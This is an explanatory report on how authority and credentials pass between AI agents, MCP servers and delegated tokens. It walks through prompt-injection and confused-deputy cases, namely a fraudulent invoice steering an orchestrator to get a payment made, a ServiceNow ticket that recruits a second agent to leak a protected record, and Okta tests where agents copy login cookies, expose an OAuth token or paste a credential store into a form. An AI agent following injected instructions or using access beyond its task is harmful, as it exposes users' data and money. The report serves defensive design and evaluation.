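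Okta sells this as Cross App Access. Auth0, which Okta owns, says in *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) that the extension was added to the protocol in November 2025, and WorkOS reports that it became stable in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude products can use it, as can servers from companies including Asana and Figma. Atlassian describes its support as a private beta.

This should stop the proxy attack at servers that accept only this route, because an identity provider would not issue a statement for the attacker's unapproved client. If the server also lets clients register themselves, the attacker can register one that way instead. The arrangement also reduces consent fatigue, but one careless approval by an administrator affects everyone.

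The extension's documentation says that withdrawing an employee's access takes effect immediately across all clients, which seems too strong. Under IETF's *ID JWT Authz Grant* (2026), the draft standard behind the extension, the MCP server's authorization server keeps independent control of its access tokens. The identity provider can refuse to issue new statements at once, but a token already issued would presumably work until it expired or the authorization server cancelled it.

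### Do deployed servers follow the rules?

Zhou and colleagues used internet search tools to find 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers they looked at seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. Their search could not find servers inside private networks.

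They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers for nine kinds of flaw and found at least one in every server. In 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any return address. All 119 supported self-registration, because the testing method required it, so these rates don't apply to servers that register clients in other ways. The tests also predate the July 2026 revision.

The results suggest that the features the proxy attack relies on are common. Of the 119 servers, 114 accepted any return address and 81 acted as clients of an outside service, so at least 76 must have done both. In 72, the consent step failed to show the return address, so at least 29 must have had all three features. This doesn't establish that the attack would work on those 29, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether servers remember consent separately for each client, check a token's audience or forward tokens.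 They do cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that servers commonly reuse stored authorization from one tool call to the next, regardless of who is calling, which could let a user with few rights benefit from an earlier caller's authorization.

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that 35% of the sampled servers hosted outside the Smithery platform allowed unauthenticated access. None of the servers on Smithery did, because its gateway requires a token before a client can connect. The outside group appears to have been small, with detailed data on only seven open servers. Still, the difference is a good reason for hosting companies to require authentication by default, since individual developers don't always do so.

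### What a server still can't tell

Suppose a mail server follows every rule in the protocol's July 2026 revision, and a stranger's email gets an employee's agent to send out contracts. The server receives a token that correctly names it as the intended recipient and, usually, the name of the client. But the protocol doesn't require a field for the content that prompted the call or for the call's purpose.

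The protocol's step-up consent doesn't add this information. A server can refuse a call and name the scope it requires, and the client then asks the user to approve that scope. The client should also ask to keep the scopes it already had, so a permission granted for one message remains available for the next.

In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale proposes attaching a signed record to each tool call. Software outside the model would create the record from a fingerprint of the user's request and the operation the request calls for, and the tool would refuse any other operation. If the user asked for a summary of a PDF, hidden text in the PDF couldn't make the agent change a customer's email address. Kale reports no test of the idea. The scheme would run into the matching problem that El Helou and colleagues studied, and the record would have to include the recipient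 to keep mail from going to the stranger.

Kale also suggests splitting risky actions into a draft and a separate confirmation step, which checks that the draft is recent and may ask a person to approve it. A hijacked agent could write the draft and confirm it a moment later, so the person's approval probably provides most of the protection.

A server could ask the client to report where an instruction came from, but the client would need the tracing function that Siu and colleagues describe as an open problem. The GitHub attack of May 2025 could therefore succeed against a server that followed all the current rules, because the token would name the right server and the client would be the user's own.

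## What happens to authority when one agent delegates to another?

In some systems, an orchestrating agent splits the user's request into parts and passes them to sub-agents, which have their own tools and often their own credentials. A limit on the user's request can disappear in this handoff, even when every credential is genuine and every service checks it correctly.

Suppose an employee in the accounts department asks an orchestrating agent to summarise the month's supplier invoices. The orchestrator holds a token that only allows it to read them. One invoice is from a fraudster and includes a note saying that €4,800 is overdue and must be paid into a new bank account today. The orchestrator treats the note as part of its task. It can't make the payment itself, because the payment service would reject a read-only token. But the company also has a finance agent for paying approved invoices,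 so the orchestrator sends that agent the account number and asks it to pay the balance. The finance agent calls the payment service with its own credential, which is valid and permits payments, so the payment goes through.

The read-only limit disappeared when the orchestrator handed the job to the finance agent. Until then the limit was in the orchestrator's token, where the payment service could have enforced it. The message to the finance agent contained a job and an account number but no limit, and the finance agent's own credential had never had one. Earlier, the company had lost track of who wrote the instruction when the harness put the invoice and the employee's request into one context. That is hard to prevent, but losing the limit should be easier to prevent because ordinary software could read the limit and pass it on.

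Like Hardy's compiler, the finance agent used its own authority on a target that someone else named. The employee hadn't asked for a payment, but checking the employee's permissions wouldn't have stopped it either, since people in accounts are often allowed to pay invoices.

### Acting as the user, or for the user

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) defines a standard way to carry a user's authority past the first program. A program sends the authorization server the token it received and gets back a new one for the next service. The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the program gets the user's rights within some defined context, and the next service can't tell the program apart from the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the user.

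If the finance agent had used Token Exchange with delegation, its token might have contained these fields:

```
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" (subject) identifies the employee. The outer "act" (actor) identifies the program now using the token, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the program that acted before. Together they record the delegation chain, the sequence of principals through which authority passed.

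From this record, an investigator could see that the finance agent made the payment for the employee after a request from the orchestrator. With an impersonation token, the employee would appear to have paid the fraudster personally. But the payment goes through with either token, because the scope includes payments. Only the "scope" field limits what the finance agent can do here, and adding names to the chain doesn't change that field.

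Under the standard, a service must decide whether to allow a request using only the top-level fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". The payment service therefore can't refuse a payment because the orchestrator appears in a nested entry, even if the service's operator knows that the orchestrator should never cause one.

Jones and colleagues do allow for narrower tokens. The client can request a smaller scope, and the authorization server can apply its own policy to what it issues. A token can also have a "may_act" field, which restricts who receives the authority by naming a party allowed to act for the user. But the standard does not require the new token to permit less than the old one, and it leaves the trust arrangements to whoever runs the system. It also doesn't stop an agent from bypassing the exchange and using a credential it already has, as the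 finance agent did.

### How the limits get lost

It helps to treat authority as a set of permitted actions. Let A₀ be what the user granted and Aᵢ be what the i-th agent in the chain can do. Attenuation, meaning that authority narrows as it passes along, requires

Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ,

so that no agent ever holds more than the one before it.

An orchestrator that forwards its own token to every sub-agent satisfies this condition, because the two sets are equal. The result can still be bad. If the orchestrator can read mail, edit files and pay invoices, so can a sub-agent whose whole job is to convert currencies, and so can anyone who hijacks it. Sotiropoulos's coding assistant, whose powerful GitHub token leaked to a second agent, is an example of such inherited excess. A stricter condition would be

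Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ ∩ Tᵢ₊₁,

where Tᵢ₊₁ is the set of actions the sub-agent's task requires. Software can check the original condition by comparing two lists. The stricter one needs somebody to work out T for each task, which is the problem El Helou and colleagues gave to a language model, with mixed results.

The invoice payment broke the weaker condition as well. The orchestrator had only read access, but it got a payment made by messaging a finance agent that already held a payment credential. The orchestrator never granted any authority it lacked, so a system that inspects only formal grants would have found nothing wrong. An authorization server can make a similar mistake during a token exchange if it checks which scopes the requesting agent may have in general but ignores the scope of the token the agent presents.

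Authority can also outlast the task. Suppose the finance agent exchanges a token at 10:04 for a new one that lasts an hour. At 10:05 the employee cancels the task, and the company immediately withdraws the orchestrator's token. The finance agent's token may still work until 11:04, because Token Exchange creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Jones and colleagues write that passing on a revocation may be desirable but is up to each implementation. One of their sample exchanges returns a token that lasts an hour, and another returns one that lasts a minute, which is much safer.

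### One agent recruits another at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells companies software for managing support tickets and other internal requests. Agents on its Now Assist platform can find each other and share work without anyone connecting them. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, used this to read a ticket he wasn't allowed to see.

In the test AppOmni describes, Costello gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to add the contents of another ticket, which the user had no right to open. The description also told the agent to find other agents if it couldn't do this alone.

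The first agent couldn't change records, so when the administrator asked it to deal with the ticket, the platform looked for an agent that could. The second agent opened the protected ticket and copied its contents into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send records out by email.

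Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, because Now Assist agents by default use the permissions of whoever starts the task. Delegating to the second agent gave the first access to better tools but no additional rights. Companies sometimes split tools among agents so that the one reading untrusted text can do little harm. That split gave no protection in Costello's test, because the first agent could use the tools of any discoverable agent on its team.

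A grant that covered only the ticket under discussion would have stopped the leak, because the second agent could not have opened the other ticket. An exact delegation record would not have helped, since it would only have shown the administrator as the subject, the second agent as the current actor and the first agent as the previous actor.

ServiceNow told Costello that the platform was working as intended, and clarified its documentation. He partly agreed, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", as quoted by The Hacker News (2025). By default, agents that a company publishes to the same channel join the same team and become discoverable. The fault therefore lies in these defaults, even if the behaviour is intended.

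AppOmni recommends putting agents in small, single-purpose teams and having a person approve each action by a tool that changes records or sends email. It says the attack works only when tools run without such approval. Both measures look sensible, but AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour. The account of ServiceNow's position also comes from AppOmni.

### Testing a broker that narrows authority

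In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ask what a multi-agent system can still guarantee if an attacker controls everything its models write. They require that even a completely hijacked agent be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. This requirement does not depend on how often models follow injected instructions.

The paper covers four threats. A confused deputy uses legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose. A thief copies a token and uses it from elsewhere. Injected text gets an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need. An attacker takes over a sub-agent whose authority is broader than its job requires. The paper derives eight requirements from these threats. The table lists each requirement with its rating for the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 authorization rules.

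| Requirement | Threats it addresses | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's authority is traceable to a person's grant | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent | Partial |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | Confused deputy, extra permissions, compromised sub-agent | None |
| A token works only for the program it was issued to | Token theft | Partial |
| Credentials expire quickly | Token theft, extra permissions | Full |
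| Keys and secrets change automatically | Token theft | Partial |
| Revocation reaches every checkpoint promptly | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent | Partial |
| A tamper-evident log ties each privileged action to its chain | All four, after the fact | None |
| Infrastructure outside the model decides what to allow | All four | Partial |

The other products they assessed are LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are libraries for building agents. By default, none met any of the eight requirements or stopped any of the four threats. The Model Context Protocol did slightly better, with partial protection against token theft, because a token issued for one server won't work at another.

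The evidence behind these ratings varies. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the Model Context Protocol's specification. They also rate the protocol inconsistently across two tables. In the second, which compares standards, they give it no credit for changing keys or for revocation, and partial credit for logging. They invite readers to challenge individual ratings, and those three need rechecking. The finding about narrowing doesn't depend on them, since the protocol gets no credit for narrowing in either table.

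The three libraries aren't presented as authorization systems, as the paper acknowledges, and developers can add checks to any of them. But many developers will keep the defaults, which let a hijacked agent's calls through.

Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that meets all eight requirements, and no published method for combining standards each time one agent delegates to another. Token Exchange can record a chain of delegation and issue short-lived tokens, but it only partly supports narrowing permissions. Macaroons support narrowing because they are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but never remove them. Other standards tie a token to one program or change keys automatically.

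One implementation uses a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. When an agent delegates, the broker issues a new short-lived token that permits no more than the old one and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and its restrictions without using a model, and logs the chain of delegation. Cancelling a token also cancels all tokens derived from it.

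In the invoice example, the orchestrator would have had to ask the broker for a token for the finance agent. The broker could only have issued one for reading invoices, and would have refused the payment. This protection fails if the finance agent can still reach the payment service another way, such as with its old credential.

In tests, the broker blocked all four threats and resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but this is weak evidence because random or altered tokens should fail any properly implemented signature check. A stolen token worked for an attacker who could also pass as the agent it belonged to. The paper assumes that agents' identities are secure and reports this result as the limit of that assumption. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is too short a delay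 to justify leaving out the check.

One test used 2,000 randomly generated scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents shared one broad token, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5.

Both numbers follow largely from the design. A shared token permits everything, so a compromised sub-agent can reach every action in the environment. A narrowed token permits only the actions in the sub-task, which averaged 1.5 in these scenarios. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the fact that reach under the broker stays the same as a deployment grows, which is an advantage for a company with thousands of tools. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone could choose the right few actions for a real request, because the test program supplied them.

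The claim to block confused deputies also needs qualification. The paper defines that threat as a case where "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended". The broker checks signatures, revocation, identity and restrictions, but none of these checks shows whether a use was intended, so it can stop misuse only when the action falls outside the grant. If the employee had asked the agents to pay the month's invoices, the grant would have included payments, and the fraudster's invoice might have gone through with the rest. Restrictions on the payee or the amount would help, as long as they weren't taken from the invoice itself.

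Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI and present its product, LLM Shield, as a commercial implementation of the same principles. Their results come from the small broker, not LLM Shield. The company hasn't released the broker, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Dantuluri and Sundi also haven't built the broker into any of the libraries they assessed or tried it with a live model.

### Proposals for a standard

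*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argued that existing identity systems were the right foundation and proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect to agents. Most later proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, also build on existing systems. Nearly all of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless renewed.

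The broadest proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), comes from people at companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. It explains how to combine existing protocols and defines no new ones. It says tools should not forward the tokens they receive. A service made of several parts should instead exchange an incoming access token for a "transaction token", which is tied to one transaction and its details. A thief who finds a transaction token in a log file can't use it for a different transaction or a larger amount.

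This protects a transaction from changes after the token exists. If the orchestrator has already asked for €4,800 to go to the fraudster, the transaction token will carry that amount. Somebody has to translate a task such as "summarise the invoices" into a permission such as "read only" before any token can enforce it. Kasselman and colleagues leave that step outside their draft and expect it to happen during planning, before the agent asks for access. But an agent often decides to involve another agent after it has begun reading, when its context may already contain a hostile document.

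They help more with cancelled tasks. Services can subscribe to notices that a session has ended or that a token may have been stolen, and must stop using the affected tokens when they receive one. In the earlier timeline, such a notice could have disabled the finance agent's token at 10:05. Subscribing is optional, so a company would need to confirm that the payment service subscribes.

An IETF working group has since adopted this draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's status page, last updated in September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which isn't yet a standard and may change considerably before it is final.

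Other drafts deal with narrower problems, and most are the work of individuals with no official standing:

- Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would identify the particular agent when asking a user for consent, and record the chain from user to agent in the token. Their draft expired in February 2026.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, and proposes one.
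- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, uses Token Exchange to narrow authority and adds no new token fields, which should make it easier to adopt.
- *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several extensions, including evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps.

One proposal is to make the chain itself harder to fake. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unreviewed write-up on a mailing list, points out that the nested "act" entries have no protection of their own. It argues that someone with two genuine tokens could combine their entries into a history that never happened, such as one where an approval agent seems to have handled the fraudster's invoice. Authorization servers normally sign the whole token, so an attacker couldn't edit one and would presumably need a server to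 issue the mixed chain. Because services must ignore earlier actors when deciding on access, a false history would mainly mislead auditors, though it would become more dangerous if services started trusting the chain.

*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new field containing a chain of delegation events that services can verify cryptographically. According to the paper, the field would also prevent agents from gaining privileges along the chain. The June version, Liu's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), expires on 8 December 2026 unless renewed.

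Even a verifiable chain may not capture how agents delegate, because, as Surapani and colleagues observe, delegation can branch and merge. A finance agent might act on both an invoice from the orchestrator and an approval from a manager's agent, but a nested "act" field has room for only one previous actor at each level. The finance agent would also need to keep its two sources of authority apart for each call, which Tymshare's engineers tried to do by letting the compiler switch between its two authorities.

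### Crossing between organisations

Suppose the company has outsourced its payments, and the finance agent belongs to an accounting firm. The company's authorization server can't issue tokens that the firm's services accept. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get a token that they do accept. The orchestrator exchanges its token at the company's server for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the firm's server, which issues a token for the firm's services. According to the draft's abstract (IETF, 2026), every boundary uses the same protocol, so the same exchange happens again if the firm passes the work to a bank.

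This proposal is the furthest along, and by 21 August 2026 it was in the queue for publication as a Proposed Standard. Companies with a shared identity provider can already use a related method, which underlies the Model Context Protocol's enterprise extension.

The exchange carries the user's identity across the boundary, but permissions are harder to compare because each service defines what its own scopes mean. The firm may have no scope called "invoices:read", or may have one that also covers suppliers' bank details. The condition Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ requires both sets to use the same list of actions, and here they don't. Somebody at the firm has to decide which of its permissions match the company's, and a mistake can widen the delegated authority even when both servers work correctly.

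Organisations may also want to hide parts of the chain. An auditor would like to see every agent that handled a payment, but the company may not want to reveal how its internal systems are organised. Kasselman and colleagues say that deployments should keep enough records to reconstruct the whole sequence across services, but disclose to another party only what it needs for its decision. Deployments can do both if each side keeps its own log and the logs share an identifier, but an investigation then needs every company involved to cooperate.

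The company also can't see what other credentials the firm's agent holds. It can send a token that only permits reading invoices, and the firm's server can enforce that limit exactly. But the finance agent's job is to pay invoices, so it probably has its own payment credential, and only the firm can stop it from using that credential at the orchestrator's request.

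## How do agents add to unmanaged machine accounts, and why does it matter?

The finance agent's payment credential is a non-human identity, meaning an account, key or certificate used by software rather than a person. Companies have had these for decades and often lose track of them. Agents add more quickly, partly because employees with no security training can now create agents. Every forgotten identity still has authority that a deceived agent or a thief could use.

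Most non-human identities take one of these forms:

- A service account is an account on a system that belongs to a program, such as a support agent's account on the customer database.
- An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request to another service. It usually works for whoever holds it.
- An integration token is an access token that connects one company's product to another's, often through OAuth.
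- A workload certificate is a signed file that identifies a running program, and often expires within hours.

### From creation to removal

Agents cause problems at every stage of managing a machine account. A well-run company treats such an account somewhat like an employee's. Someone explains what the account is for, a named person takes responsibility for it, and the program uses it only for that job. The company replaces the key periodically (rotation) and deletes the account when the job ends.

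Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, gives an example of how an unmanaged machine account gets created in its report *The Agentic Pulse*. A sales manager builds a chatbot, gives it an administrator's key to their company's Salesforce records and shares it with the whole sales organisation. Dozens of people now have an administrator's powers through the chatbot, without any security review, and may not know it.

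It is often unclear who is responsible for such a chatbot. Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that responsibility is less clear than it was for older service accounts, because business users create many of the agents. If the sales manager changes jobs, the key keeps working and nobody in particular is responsible for it.

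Rotating a key is hard when it is both shared and static. Okta's *Threat Research* defines a shared secret as one that more than one user knows or that exists in more than one place, and a static secret as one that is not replaced for long periods. Replacing such a key breaks every program that still has the old copy. If nobody has a list of the copies, people will tend not to replace the key.

Removal may be the weakest stage in managing machine accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a pattern of short projects leaving permanent credentials behind, and many AI projects begin as short experiments. OWASP's 2025 list of the top ten risks from non-human identities ranks improper offboarding, the failure to remove old accounts, first. The list also includes leaked secrets, long-lived secrets, excessive privileges and the reuse of one identity for several purposes.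 None of its ten headings covers a program that holds a valid credential and is misled into using it.

### How many forgotten credentials are there?

Token Security looked at agentic chatbots, which it defines as chatbots with access to a company's systems, services or data. It found that 65.4% of them had never been used but still had working access, and that 51% of the chatbots' actions in outside systems used hard-coded credentials, which are fixed keys written into the settings, instead of OAuth. According to Apelblat, this is because a fixed key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working and most business users don't understand OAuth.

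These figures come from Token Security's customers, and companies that buy a product for finding stray agents may have more of them than most. The report doesn't give the number of customers or chatbots. It also doesn't give the chatbots' ages, so the 65.4% could include some built just before the count.

An unused chatbot is less dangerous than the figure suggests because these chatbots act only when a person prompts them, so a hostile email can't trigger an idle one. The danger comes from the people who can open it. Everyone in the organisation could access 28.8% of the agentic chatbots, and 41% of those with outside tools could change data as well as read it.

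Zhou and colleagues' survey of public MCP servers gives better evidence on fixed keys because it doesn't depend on one vendor's customers. Just under half of the servers that required any authentication relied on fixed credentials. This is close to Token Security's 51% and makes that figure easier to believe, although the agreement may be partly luck because the survey counted servers and Token Security counted chatbot actions.

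A January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals found unknown agents in 82% of enterprises. The Paypers reports that only 21% of the organisations had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. The 82% figure doesn't show how many unknown agents companies have, since a company that found one counts the same as a company that found hundreds.

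Security companies' published estimates range from about 10 to well over 100 machine identities per employee. Much of the difference probably comes from what they count. Suppose a company has 100 employees, 300 service accounts, 2,000 API keys and 9,000 workload certificates. Counting only service accounts gives 3 machine identities per employee. Adding the keys gives 23, and adding the certificates gives 113. A company that replaced its old fixed keys with short-lived certificates would be safer but could easily end up with a higher ratio, so the ratio is a poor guide to risk. For a single company, the number of credentials with no owner or no recent use is more useful.

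### What a deceived agent can do with an old key

A forgotten key becomes part of an agent's authority as soon as the agent can reach it. Suppose a developer lets a coding agent work in a folder of old projects, and one settings file contains a key to the customer database. Even if the agent's task has nothing to do with customers, a hostile instruction on a web page could get it to read and use the key. Someone reviewing the agent's official permissions would not have seen the database listed.

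*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes an agent that looked for access in roughly this way. Okta's researchers asked it to search X, the social network. A browser on the computer was logged in to a test account, but the agent started a separate browser that wasn't. It then accepted a suggestion to copy the login cookies from the first browser into the second. The attempt failed for technical reasons.

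Token Security reports that 68.6% of its customers' agents were local agents, which run on an employee's own computer. A local agent has no identity of its own and uses the employee's logins. Its reach therefore depends on all the access that person has accumulated, including any left over from an old job in the same company.

### What the log shows

A shared account also hides who asked for an action. Suppose Sarah, the customer service manager, looks up a customer through an assistant that a hundred employees use. If the records system knows only about the assistant's service account, its log entry might look like this:

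```
10:02:14  account=svc-support  action=read  record=customer/2207
```

A system that also receives the agent's name and the user's could record more:

```
10:02:14  account=svc-support  agent=support-assistant  user=sarah
          action=read  record=customer/2207
```

From the shorter entry, an investigator knows that one of a hundred people probably caused the lookup, but the longer one includes Sarah's name, so the investigator can ask her about it. The company can also notice if she looks up 4,000 customers on a Sunday, which would be hard to spot among everyone else's lookups under a shared account. The harness has to fill in the user's name from the login session, because a hijacked model could write any name.

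Local agents leave the opposite gap, because their actions appear under the employee's name with no mention of an agent. Token Security says it is often impossible to tell the employee's actions from the agent's without monitoring software on the computer itself. Sarah could get the blame for something her assistant did after reading a stranger's email.

Even the longer entry, which would correctly name Sarah and her assistant, doesn't identify that stranger. An investigator would also need a record of what the assistant had read. Apelblat describes a support ticket that asks for new credentials for an administrator's account. One agent copies the account number from the ticket and passes it to another agent, which is allowed to reset anyone's credentials and resets the administrator's. Neither agent checks whether the sender has any right to the account. Security staff see "a series of technically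 valid events" that looks like normal automation, but they don't see the prompt or the handoff that led to it.

Surapani and colleagues want every significant action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, they found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

### Thieves who take the credential

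Someone who steals an agent's credential doesn't have to deceive the agent. The largest known case involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, which held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

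Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the thief used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of customer data. The thief then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would open other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

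This was theft and not a confused deputy attack, because nobody steered the chat agent. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, which ended the thief's access through them, but customers still had to find and replace the passwords exposed in the exported records. The logs survived, but the thief's queries came through the same connection as Drift's own, so Larsen and colleagues published lists of network addresses and software labels to help customers tell them apart.

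LiteLLM is an open-source package that passes requests to many companies' language models, so it often runs on machines that hold valuable keys. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Once installed, either version searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

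The attackers had first stolen LiteLLM's own publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that they think the theft happened through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build. The build system kept the credentials as fixed values in an environment that every step shared, and the step that ran Trivy did not specify a version. When attackers compromised Trivy, the build ran their version, which could read the credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

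Akamai relays a report that the attackers got into Trivy with a token that still worked three weeks after it was stolen through a misconfigured automated job. Jobs of the type it names run with a project's own permissions when an outsider proposes a change, so the first step may have been a confused deputy attack without any AI. After that, the attackers took credentials and used them directly.

Willison (2026) cites a count, based on public download data, of 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. As with Cline, the number of downloads isn't the number of affected machines. According to the same count, 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions, so some people may have installed LiteLLM without choosing it.

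The security instructor Kenneth Hartman gives a much larger estimate, 500,000 corporate identities, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*. He cites no source for it, and it doesn't appear in LiteLLM's statements. He also blames the way LiteLLM's gateway gathers many keys in one place. That is a fair worry about the product, but according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who ran the official gateway image were unaffected because its components were pinned to specific versions.

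### Agents that give the credential away

An attacker can also steer an agent into handing over its own credentials. Kirk and Daly tested this on OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorised Cline release had installed. They played an attacker who had taken over the Telegram account a user relied on to control an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the agent to show an OAuth token on the computer's screen instead of in the chat, because the chat would be insecure, and it agreed. They then reset the agent so that it lost the conversation and asked it for a screenshot, which it sent to the chat with the token visible.

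The attacker here steered the agent that held the credential before taking the credential itself. The agent could not detect that someone else was using its owner's account, so a stricter login for the chat would have helped at least as much as stricter checks by the agent.

In another test, which involved no attacker, an agent had to fill in an enquiry form on the website of a fictional pie business. The form asked for an email address, and the agent entered its entire credential store, including passwords and a GitHub token. The agent was running on a small model built without the usual safeguards.

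Kirk and Daly don't report how many times they tried each test, so their results show that such leaks can happen but not how often. Okta also sells products for this problem. Kirk told IT Brew that anyone trying to trick an agent has to work "long and slow" (*How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*).

The security company BeyondTrust found a different route in AgentCore, Amazon's service for building and running agents. AgentCore lets agents run code in an isolated environment called a sandbox. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that the researcher Sergio Garcia could run his own commands in the sandbox by supplying a specially written name for a software package. If the customer had given the sandbox a role with permissions on Amazon's cloud, AWS, those commands could collect the role's credentials.

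Garcia bypassed the model to control the software directly, then took the software's credentials. AWS fixed the flaw in April 2026, but Garcia got past the fix, and AWS released another in July. In *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), AWS tells customers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated text to the function that installs packages. Without this flaw, many security teams would have considered the setup good, because the sandbox wasn't breached and the credentials were temporary. But AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the sandbox gets its credentials from a service inside its own virtual machine. An attacker who could still run commands there could presumably get new credentials when the old ones expired.

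### What better account management can fix

The easiest remedies are to keep an inventory of credentials and name an owner for each. The inventory lets a company find keys nobody uses, and the owner can say whether deleting one would break anything. Deleting an unused key stops both thieves and deceived agents from using it. Local agents make the inventory harder to compile because their credentials can be spread across many files. Token Security found more than ten configuration files per agent in different places on the employee's computer. Both remedies do little about the risk from an agent in daily use, because its credential already has an owner and is still needed.

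Workload identity removes the need to store a fixed key in a settings file, where it could leak. The best-known standard for it is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is software that implements it. When a program starts, SPIRE checks facts that the program can't easily fake, such as the machine it runs on and the system account it runs under. If these match an entry made by an administrator, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate with the program's name. The program presents this certificate to other services and renews it by passing the check again.

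But SPIFFE identifies the program, not the person using it. If a hundred employees share one running assistant, all their requests carry the same certificate, so the harness has to pass on the user's name separately.

Software publishers have started using a similar method, PyPI's Trusted Publishing, in which a build job proves which project it belongs to and gets a short-lived credential for that release. Telnyx adopted it after the same attackers compromised its package, and LiteLLM began moving to it. A malicious scanner would no longer find a permanent publishing key, but it might still misuse the build job's identity while the job was running, so Dholakia and Jaff also plan to run security scans and publishing in separate environments.

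A credential broker goes further by keeping long-term credentials away from the agent. In Hartman's design, submitted to the IETF as a draft, the agent sends the broker its SPIFFE identity and a description of what it needs. One component decides whether to approve the request but can't see the credentials. Another holds the credentials but issues a token only if it receives a signed approval. Low-risk requests go through automatically, moderate ones wait for a person to approve them, and the riskiest also require that person to prove their identity again.

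Hartman's example is an agent that reads performance data, queries a database, opens a support ticket and alerts staff on Slack. Normally it would hold credentials for all four services at once. With the broker, it gets a 60-second, read-only token for the performance data. Hartman says an attacker who hijacks the agent at that point can't reach the other services, because their credentials don't exist yet.

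A thief who copies the token and leaves loses access when it expires, but an attacker who is steering the agent can have it request another. The broker may well approve that request automatically, because the agent's identity is genuine and querying the database is part of its normal work. The broker is still a real improvement over four permanent keys, because it would block requests outside the agent's normal work or refer them to a person.

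Hartman would also plant fake credentials among the real ones. If anyone tried to use a fake, the broker would revoke the agent's access and alert the security team. This would work well against the leak in the pie-shop test, because whoever collected the list would probably try a fake eventually. The fakes wouldn't catch a deceived mail assistant that uses only its proper token.

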